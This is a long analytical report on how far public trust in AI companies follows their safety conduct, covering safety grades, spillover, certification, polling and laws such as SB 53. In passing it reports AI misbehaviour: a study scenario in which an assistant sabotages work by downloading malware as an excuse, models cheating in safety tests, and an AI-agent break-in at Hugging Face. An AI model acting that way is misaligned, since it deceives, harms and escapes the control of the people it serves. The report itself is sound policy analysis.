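All participants would then say how much they trust each of the six companies, with a "don't know" option, and answer again a month later. The researchers could also let them choose a free subscription to one of the companies' chatbots, to see whether the grades affect behaviour.

If the grades help people tell companies apart, the gap in trust between Anthropic and xAI should be wider in the group that saw all six grades than in the group that saw satisfaction scores. But the grades might also lower trust in every company. Someone who vaguely trusts Anthropic could easily trust it less after learning that its C+ was the best grade in the industry. Trust would then be closer to what the graders might think appropriate, but the companies would still rank in the same order. The group that read only about xAI would show whether one company's F damages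 trust in the others.

Inventing grades for real companies would deceive participants, but researchers could instead use real measures that rank the companies differently. Anthropic leads OpenAI in the index, while OpenAI's best model cheated less than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests. Researchers could show some participants only the grades and others only the cheating rates, then check whether each group had more trust in the company that did better on the measure it saw.

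The experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the share who trust a company. If half of the participants didn't come back after a month, each of the four groups would have to start with 3,200 people, for a total of nearly 13,000. That is a lot for an academic study, but only a quarter of the number of Americans in Anthropic's public opinion survey.

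### Blame for one AI's failure

Research on spillover is more advanced than research on grades. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people on how news of one government algorithm's failure affects expectations of another. In one study, participants read a version of a real news story from Arkansas, in which a disabled woman's home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such mistakes in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In a nationally representative sample that read a different story, the averages were 4.81 and 4.30.

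People with technical knowledge showed the gap too. It was about the same size in a sample of technology workers, and in another study it was no smaller among people who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to people thinking that algorithms are all much the same. When they told participants that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. In a separate study, the effect also disappeared if a human would make the final decision.

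Every participant in these studies read about a failure, so the studies can't show how much the news itself changed expectations. They show only that, after a failure, people expected more errors from algorithms than from humans. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a comparison without a failure. Its participants read about an assistant at work that either followed standard procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. The table shows how likely participants thought various AIs and humans were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

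| Who participants rated | After normal behaviour | After sabotage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1 (720 people)** | | | |
| The chatbot in the story | 2.63 | 4.53 | +1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| **Study 2 (684 people)** | | | |
| The AI in the story, named Ezal | 2.38 | 5.17 | +2.79 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
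| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

Participants who read that a human was the saboteur rated human assistants and humans in general. Opinion of chatbots in general moved 63% as far as opinion of the guilty chatbot. When the AI had a name, opinion of all AIs moved 39% as far as opinion of that AI. One human's sabotage didn't significantly change opinions of humanity.

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but part of the reason may be that people already had a low opinion of humans, so their opinion of AIs had more room to fall. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general.

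Neither set of studies measured trust in AI companies. Manoli and colleagues also used a single office scenario and didn't check whether the effect lasted. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* did measure trust in AI in general, which fell in both groups, but everyone had encountered a manipulative AI, so there was no comparison group that hadn't. Flagging the tactics made a further difference on only one of four questions about AI in general, the one about whether AI assistants have users' best interests in mind.

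### What spillover costs a careful company

If blame for one company's failure spreads across the industry, a careful company gains little by avoiding failures of its own. Suppose that an incident costs the company responsible L points of trust and costs each competitor a fraction s of that. The competitors' advantage over the guilty company then grows by only

(1 − s) × L.

If L is 10 points and s is 0.6, close to what Manoli and colleagues found for chatbots, the advantage is 4 points.

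The effect is more discouraging when incidents are common. If four of five companies have one such incident each and the losses simply add up, each of the four loses 10 points for its own incident and 18 for the other three, a total of 28. The fifth, more careful company loses 24 despite having no incident. Without spillover, the losses would have been 10 and 0. Preventing one incident therefore saves a company 10 points and its four competitors a combined 24, so most of the reward for its caution goes to other companies.

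The true value of s could well be lower for companies than for AI systems. In an additional study, Longoni and colleagues tested how far blame spreads from one algorithm, person or brand to others of the same kind after a scandal over miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants rated the likelihood of another algorithm failing at 5.14, compared with 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. They assumed that people, rather than algorithms, had made most of the brand's decisions. A story about "rogue AI agents" might therefore damage the whole industry, while a story about a company's weak security might damage mainly that company. The Britons who told YouGov in August that the company was mainly to blame for AI break-ins seem to think about incidents in the second way. But the comparison with brands had only about 100 people in each group, and none of them was judging an AI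 company.

Some spillover is also reasonable. The leading companies train their models in similar ways, and every model that the UK's AI Security Institute tested for cheating did cheat, so one company's failure is evidence about the others. But it is a mistake to treat the companies as interchangeable. In Longoni and colleagues' experiment, telling people that algorithms differ was enough to remove the excess blame. People get much the same message from a published table of safety grades.

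### Good news and bad news

Another difficulty for a careful company is that good news seems to affect trust less than bad news does. The classic evidence is a study by the psychologist Paul Slovic, described in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). Participants considered 45 hypothetical events at an invented nuclear power plant. Treating each event as the only one they had heard about, they said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers and by how much. Bad news moved their trust more than good news did.

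Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over risk come from participatory democracy rather than from people's ignorance or irrationality, and that technological and social changes amplify these conflicts by systematically destroying trust.

It can be logical for trust to fall more after an accident than it rises after a year without one. Suppose a careful plant has a 1% chance of an accident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. An accident is ten times as likely at the careless plant, so it is strong evidence of carelessness. A year without an accident is only 1.1 times as likely at the careful plant (99% against 90%), so it is very weak evidence of care, and it would take about 24 such years to offset one accident. Someone who trusts an AI company much less after one serious break-in, but hardly any more after a year without one, could be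 reasoning this way. This reasoning depends on accidents becoming public, so a quiet year at a secretive company is even weaker evidence of care.

Slovic's method probably exaggerates the asymmetry. Participants predicted their own reactions to single events, while in real life people see news continually and forget much of it. The good and bad events also weren't necessarily equally important, so participants may have reacted more to the bad ones because they mattered more.

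A later paper, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), reports two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries, in which people's responses to news depended on how much they already trusted the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Both trust and distrust can persist despite new information. In a September Quinnipiac poll, nearly half of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. Those people are likely to disbelieve a company that reports good safety results, whereas a well-liked brand such as Gemini might survive bad news that would ruin a less popular one.

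### Certification labels

Certification is meant to make good safety conduct visible by marking systems that meet a standard. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used automated financial advice said certifications were very important when choosing a financial adviser.

Experiments with actual labels have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which they didn't consistently increase it. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* mentions a 2024 study of AI certification labels that found no effect.

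A "trust tipping point" may explain the mixed results: beyond it, a system seems trustworthy enough that a label adds nothing. The two papers disagree about the least trustworthy systems. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, labels work on any system below the tipping point, while *Bridging the Communication Gap* describes them as most effective for moderately trustworthy systems and weaker at both extremes. The difference would matter for a company like xAI, because if labels work best on the least trusted systems, the companies with the worst reputations have the most to gain from an undemanding certificate.

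Labels may also need time to become familiar. *Bridging the Communication Gap* notes that researchers who had found that labels had no effect in online shopping found a strong effect years later. People who first see an AI label in an experiment don't know who awards it or what a company has to do to get it, so they have little reason to react. A short experiment could miss an effect that appears after ten years of regular use.

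Trust tracks conduct if a label raises trust and only careful companies can get it. Label experiments test the first condition and usually assume the second, so even a clear increase in trust would not be enough to show that trust tracks conduct.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards showing each restaurant's hygiene grade, for display in its window, which let economists test whether safety grades can change what people choose. The case is a useful comparison for AI because customers can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen any more than they can inspect an AI company's safety tests. The county didn't assign the cards at random, but economists could treat the policy as a natural experiment by comparing Los Angeles before and after the change with the rest of California.

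Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, found three changes:

- Customers' choices began to depend on hygiene, so a restaurant whose grade changed could expect its business to change too.
- Restaurants' scores in health inspections went up.
- Fewer people went to hospital with illnesses carried by food. The fall was about 20%.

Jin and Leslie concluded that the hygiene grade cards had made restaurants improve, because customers moving to cleaner restaurants didn't fully explain the fall in illness. Ideally, public information about AI companies would also lead to customer pressure and then to better conduct.

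Later research undermines the most important of the three findings. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more hospital data, added records of illnesses that doctors must report, and improved the method, and the 20% reduction disappeared. The researchers also point to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which hit southern California. If an outbreak is subsiding when a policy begins, illness will fall whether or not the policy works.

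Without the fall in illness as evidence, it is less certain that kitchens got cleaner. Inspection scores could rise because restaurants improved or because inspectors became reluctant to give grades that would drive customers away. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) cites research by Ho, who found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. This criticism least affects the finding that customers changed their behaviour in response to the grades, though the grades may not have been a reliable guide to hygiene.

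### How AI differs from restaurants

In an article from UCLA, Leslie says the cards influenced customers because they are easy to understand, people see them just before deciding whether to go in, and getting the information takes no effort.

The AI Safety Index already gives AI companies simple grades, but almost nobody sees them when choosing a chatbot. A ChatGPT or Gemini user would have to know the index exists, search for it and find the right company. Many people also don't choose their chatbot, because it came with their phone or their employer picked it.

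Restaurants also have an official inspector, who can look in the fridge. The index's reviewers have no such access to AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute is more like a health inspector, but it doesn't give each company an overall grade.

A single grade works best when everyone wants the same thing, as nearly all diners want a clean kitchen. Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that grades would work less well for American health insurance plans, because one customer wants the cheapest plan and another wants the best care at any price. He also thought insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the criteria weren't the right ones. AI has both problems, since users worry about different risks and a company can improve its grade without acting more safely.

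Diners have a selfish reason to check a restaurant's hygiene card, because they are the people most likely to get ill if the restaurant is dirty. Someone who picks a chatbot from a careless company may get excellent help with their work, while the danger from its badly tested models falls mostly on other people. Users could learn about that danger from a safety grade on the login page, but they wouldn't have the diner's selfish reason to avoid it.

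## What the gap means for democratic oversight

If public trust follows safety conduct only loosely, people who want AI companies to be careful can draw different conclusions. Some expect companies to cut safety work because nobody rewards them for it. Others think general distrust of the industry is useful because it creates demand for rules. Still others worry that a trusted industry will persuade governments to let it regulate itself.

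### Safety that customers can't see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Its main example is used cars. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, so buyers offer even less, and in the extreme case no cars are sold.

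A used car's quality is already fixed when its owner decides whether to sell it, but an AI company can spend less on safety instead of leaving the market. Suppose customers would pay $130 a year for a chatbot from a careful company and $100 for one from a careless company. Serving a customer costs the careful company $100 and the careless one $80. The table shows each company's profit per customer.

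| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can tell the companies apart | $30 | $20 |
| They can't, and half the companies are careful | $15 | $35 |
| They can't, and almost every company is careless | $0 | $20 |

When customers can't tell which companies are careful, they pay every company the same price, which is $115 if half are careful. A careful company can then gain $20 per customer by cutting its safety spending. As more companies do so, customers expect less safety and the price falls towards $100. Every company ends up earning $20 per customer, although all could have earned $30 if customers had been able to tell which companies were careful.

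It would help only a little if some customers could judge. If a share t of them can tell the companies apart, and everyone pays what the product seems worth to them, being careful changes profit per customer by

30t − 20 dollars.

Under these assumptions, safety is profitable only if more than two-thirds of customers can judge it. The real threshold is unknown, but most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic.

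Even perfectly informed customers might not pay enough for careful testing, because much of the danger from a badly tested model falls on other people. If only $10 of the $30 benefit goes to the customer, a careful company can charge just $110 and earns $10, while the careless one earns $20. Better information can't solve that problem by itself, so laws or lawsuits would have to make companies pay for the harm they do to others.

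The weakened pause pledges fit Akerlof's argument, particularly as Anthropic blamed competition for weakening its own. But safety at the leading companies hasn't collapsed, and the experts' scores for the top three rose slightly in the year to July 2026. Companies still have some reason to be careful, because a bank can test a chatbot before buying it for thousands of employees, and some engineers prefer to work for a careful company. The pressure to cut precautions is probably strongest for those that only insiders can see.

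### Distrust and the demand for rules

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October. Of those surveyed, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. On data centres, 71% didn't trust big technology companies "at all" to do what is best for society, and this distrust was a key predictor of wanting regulation.

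That doesn't show that distrust causes the demand for regulation. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may both distrust the companies and want rules for them. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57% of respondents who said they love AI also wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents.

General distrust also causes problems. In the example above, customers who assume that every company is careless will pay $100 to any of them, so a careful company earns no more than a careless one. People can distrust the regulator too. In the October survey, 59% had no trust at all in the national government on data centres. These people may demand rules and then not believe that anyone is enforcing them.

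The rules people demand may also have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic asked Americans about eight areas where government might act on AI. Majorities wanted more than a minimal government role only in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). A legislature could satisfy much of the public by passing a good privacy law while still letting companies decide how to test their most powerful models.

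### Whether trust lets companies regulate themselves

People who trust AI companies more than most may still want the government involved in AI. For The Anthropic Public Record, YouGov interviewed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, a sample large enough to examine the 6% or so who used AI at least daily both for work and in their personal lives. These heavy users trusted AI companies more than other people did, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone.

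Anthropic commissioned the survey, wrote the report, and campaigns for mandatory safety testing, so the result serves its interests. But surveys it had no part in found a similar pattern. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 73% of daily users thought there was too little regulation of AI, close to the 76% in the whole sample. In Navigator Research's survey, the figures were 62% of frequent users and 66% overall.

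The 3-point difference in Anthropic's survey is too small to mean that heavy users are more eager for government involvement, but it matters that they aren't much less eager. The test has two weaknesses. First, heavy users were more trusting of every institution in the survey, including government, so their trust in regulators may have offset their trust in companies. Second, "involved" is vague, and a person who wants the government to subsidise AI research could say yes. Heavy users were also markedly less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped, so trust may weaken support for strict measures without weakening support for regulation in general.

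Companies also don't need public trust to regulate themselves. American AI companies could write their own safety rules for years because lawmakers didn't act, even though most Americans had little or no confidence in the companies to use AI responsibly. Comparing countries also gives the argument little support. The European Union has a strict AI law, and people in most member countries give ChatGPT low trust scores, as the argument would predict. But Americans trust ChatGPT about as little as the French do, and Congress has passed no comparable law.

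### Whom people trust to make the decisions

Few people want either companies or governments to have the final say about AI. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make these decisions, the lowest figure for any institution. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%.

Governments do worse than companies in some other surveys. According to Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, the federal government came last of the 25 sectors in Gallup's 2025 industry ratings, below even the pharmaceutical industry, while the computer industry was among the best rated. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, people also had more confidence in big technology companies than in their governments. Differences in how the questions were worded explain much of the disagreement between surveys.

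| What the survey asked | Companies (%) | Government (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15 | 20 (federal) |
| Navigator Research: among the three most trusted to regulate AI | 21 | 33 (a new federal agency) |
| Verasight: more trusted to determine whether an Anthropic model is safe | 14 | 30 |
| Melbourne and KPMG, advanced economies: at least moderate confidence to develop and use AI in the public's best interests | 64 | 58 |

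People tend to trust government more than companies when the question is about regulating or deciding, which they see as government's job, but they trust companies more when it is about developing and using AI, which is the companies' business. Gallup's question is broader, so someone rating "the federal government" may be thinking about taxes or the president, and could still want a federal inspector to check AI models.

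The wording of the question also matters. A third of people picked Navigator Research's proposed new agency from a list. The poll described it as similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and an agency that doesn't exist yet has no failures to hold against it. But in a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a "bipartisan" government agency to regulate AI. Few people object to the word "bipartisan", and agreeing to one proposal is easier than choosing it over other options.

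Americans' trust in their own government to regulate AI also varies with the wording of the question. In a Pew survey, 44% trusted it to regulate AI "effectively". Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 31% trusted it to do so "responsibly", the lowest share in any country surveyed.

Pew's survey covered 25 countries in 2025. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, report that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives the figures for the three largest powers:

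| Regulator | Median who trust it (%) | Median who don't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55 | 32 |
| European Union | 53 | 34 |
| United States | 37 | 48 |
| China | 27 | 60 |

Trust in a regulator seems to track its conduct no better than trust in a company does. About 70% of Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with about 40% of Greeks and Italians, although the EU's AI law, the most developed of any, covers all four countries. In Poland, the figure was 61% among people who liked the EU and 17% among those who didn't. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States on AI (54% against 36%), and in most countries supporters of the governing party were more trusting. If voters leave AI companies to a regulator, they still have to judge whether the regulator does its job well.

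Support for outside standards depends less on party or country because people can support them without endorsing a particular regulator. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The result is more convincing because the question mentioned a drawback. But the poll left open who would set the standards, and people who imagined scientists doing it might withdraw their support if a president they dislike chose the panel.

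### Whether opinion changes votes or laws

The November 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which the AI industry was a major source of campaign money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation. Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name) is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

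The clearest result was on data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes were about buildings, and a resident worried about electricity bills would vote the same way whether the company was careful or careless. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. But Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), which means many Republicans would have lost even if no AI money had been spent.

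A Democratic primary in New York came closer to a vote on safety. Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, came second after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters cared. The industry seems to have noticed the public's mood. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

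Most voters put other issues first. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for everything else. But AI is becoming a higher priority. Navigator Research asks Americans to choose five priorities for the president and Congress, and the share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Most of that rise came after the Hugging Face break-in, though the election campaign and anger about data centres may explain it just as well. Whatever the cause, people can start to see AI as a political problem even when their opinion of the technology hardly changes.

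States have acted faster than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. A bipartisan House draft from June would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes opposition from labour unions and consumer advocates. A Senate draft from September would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

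Public opinion probably helps put AI on the agenda, but it has less influence on what a law contains, because few voters follow the amendments. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature then weakened the next bill after lobbying by technology companies. A politician who voted for either version could truthfully claim to have regulated AI.

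### What oversight reveals, and to whom

Oversight can make safety conduct visible to officials without making it visible to the public. The table shows what different arrangements reveal.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: published frameworks and model reports | A company's own safety rules, the results of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Everyone | All of it, except redactions |
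| California: incident reports | Serious failures | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly summary without company names |
| California: reports on internal use | Catastrophic risks from models that a company uses itself | The same office | Nothing directly |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, results of official evaluations, serious incidents | The European Commission | Mainly what the Commission announces |
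| Independent audits | Whether a company does what it claims | The company, and a regulator if the law requires it | Depends on the law or the company |
| Whistleblowers | What managers would rather hide | Managers, officials or journalists | Only what someone publishes |

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law only requires companies to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the largest developers must then follow the safety frameworks they publish, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't.

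Outsiders have already used these documents to catch an apparent lapse. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. In May, OpenAI published a framework promising to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI is "confident" that it complied with the law, and it assessed both models under a different framework, but the watchdog objects that this framework doesn't cover loss of control. Hardly any ChatGPT users will have read the documents, but one small organisation did, and a business magazine reported its complaint.

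The public learns much less about incidents. Companies must report serious ones to the state within 15 days. The state can share these reports with lawmakers, the governor and other agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The public gets only an anonymised yearly summary (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). If a summary listed 20 incidents and one company had caused 15 of them, readers could not tell which company it was, so the news could lower trust in every company and make spillover worse.

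The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents. But the Act protects companies' confidential information, and the only document it requires every developer of these models to publish describes the content used to train the model. Europeans would therefore learn about a company's testing mainly if the Commission took action against it.

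An independent audit could reveal more than a company's own report, because the auditor can compare what the company wrote with what its engineers did. SB 53 makes companies describe the role of any outside evaluators but doesn't make them hire one. For the public to benefit, an audit law would have to require a published verdict on each company by name. It would also have to stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, or the verdicts could become inflated, as some restaurant inspection grades may have been.

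Whistleblowers can reveal things that no document would, such as a manager overruling the safety staff. SB 53 protects some of them. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to manage serious risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have less protection. The EU AI Act extends existing whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the Act.

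The public may not need to see everything AI companies do about safety. Airline passengers can't judge how well an airline maintains its engines, but they don't have to, because inspectors can ground the planes. An AI regulator with similar powers could keep companies careful even if public trust never tracked their conduct. It would also solve the problem in Akerlof's model, since no company could gain by cutting safety below the legal minimum. SB 53 doesn't go that far because it sets no minimum safety standard.

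### Objections from companies and sceptics

Critics of SB 53 say it gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, says enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint about OpenAI only partly answers this criticism. Outsiders could spot the issue because something was missing from a public document, but if a company published a risk tier based on a careless test, the document would look complete.

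In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step. They argue that rules written too early could entrench the wrong policies, so lawmakers should first collect evidence about the risks. They also accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Some contributors have an interest in the subject, as one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the office that receives the reports. Their argument for gathering evidence is reasonable, but it works only if the state collects evidence about the incidents that matter.

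When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Lawmakers could fix this by changing the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI itself asked for the law "to be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the law before. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risk, or it may have preferred to help write amendments that seemed likely anyway.

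SB 53 holds companies only to their own frameworks, so it could also encourage them to promise less. A company that publishes three vague commitments is much safer from prosecution than one that publishes ten precise ones and could break any of them. The weakened pause pledges show that companies are willing to rewrite their promises. A legal minimum would limit the problem. Grades that reward precise commitments would also help, if customers, investors or officials paid attention to the grades.

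Companies object that disclosure can expose trade secrets or help attackers. SB 53 allows redactions, and these risks are a good reason to keep some security details confidential, but not to withhold that an incident happened or which company was responsible once the weakness has been fixed.

If Congress froze state laws before a strong federal system was working, officials would lose much of the information they are only now starting to receive. A common complaint is that companies can't follow fifty different state laws, and Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook, according to Stan. Several sets of reporting deadlines would be a nuisance, but SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own.

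Disclosure can also make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. Compulsory reporting helps because it makes staying silent illegal. But inspectors would still have to check how hard each company looks for problems, and publish that alongside the number it finds.

Mistral raised a more basic objection, telling Axios that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that open models under independent scrutiny are the best check on their power. Outsiders can test an open model without the developer's permission, which would make part of its safety much easier to see. But they can test it only after the release, when it is too late to recall the model, and they can't see how carefully the company tested it beforehand.
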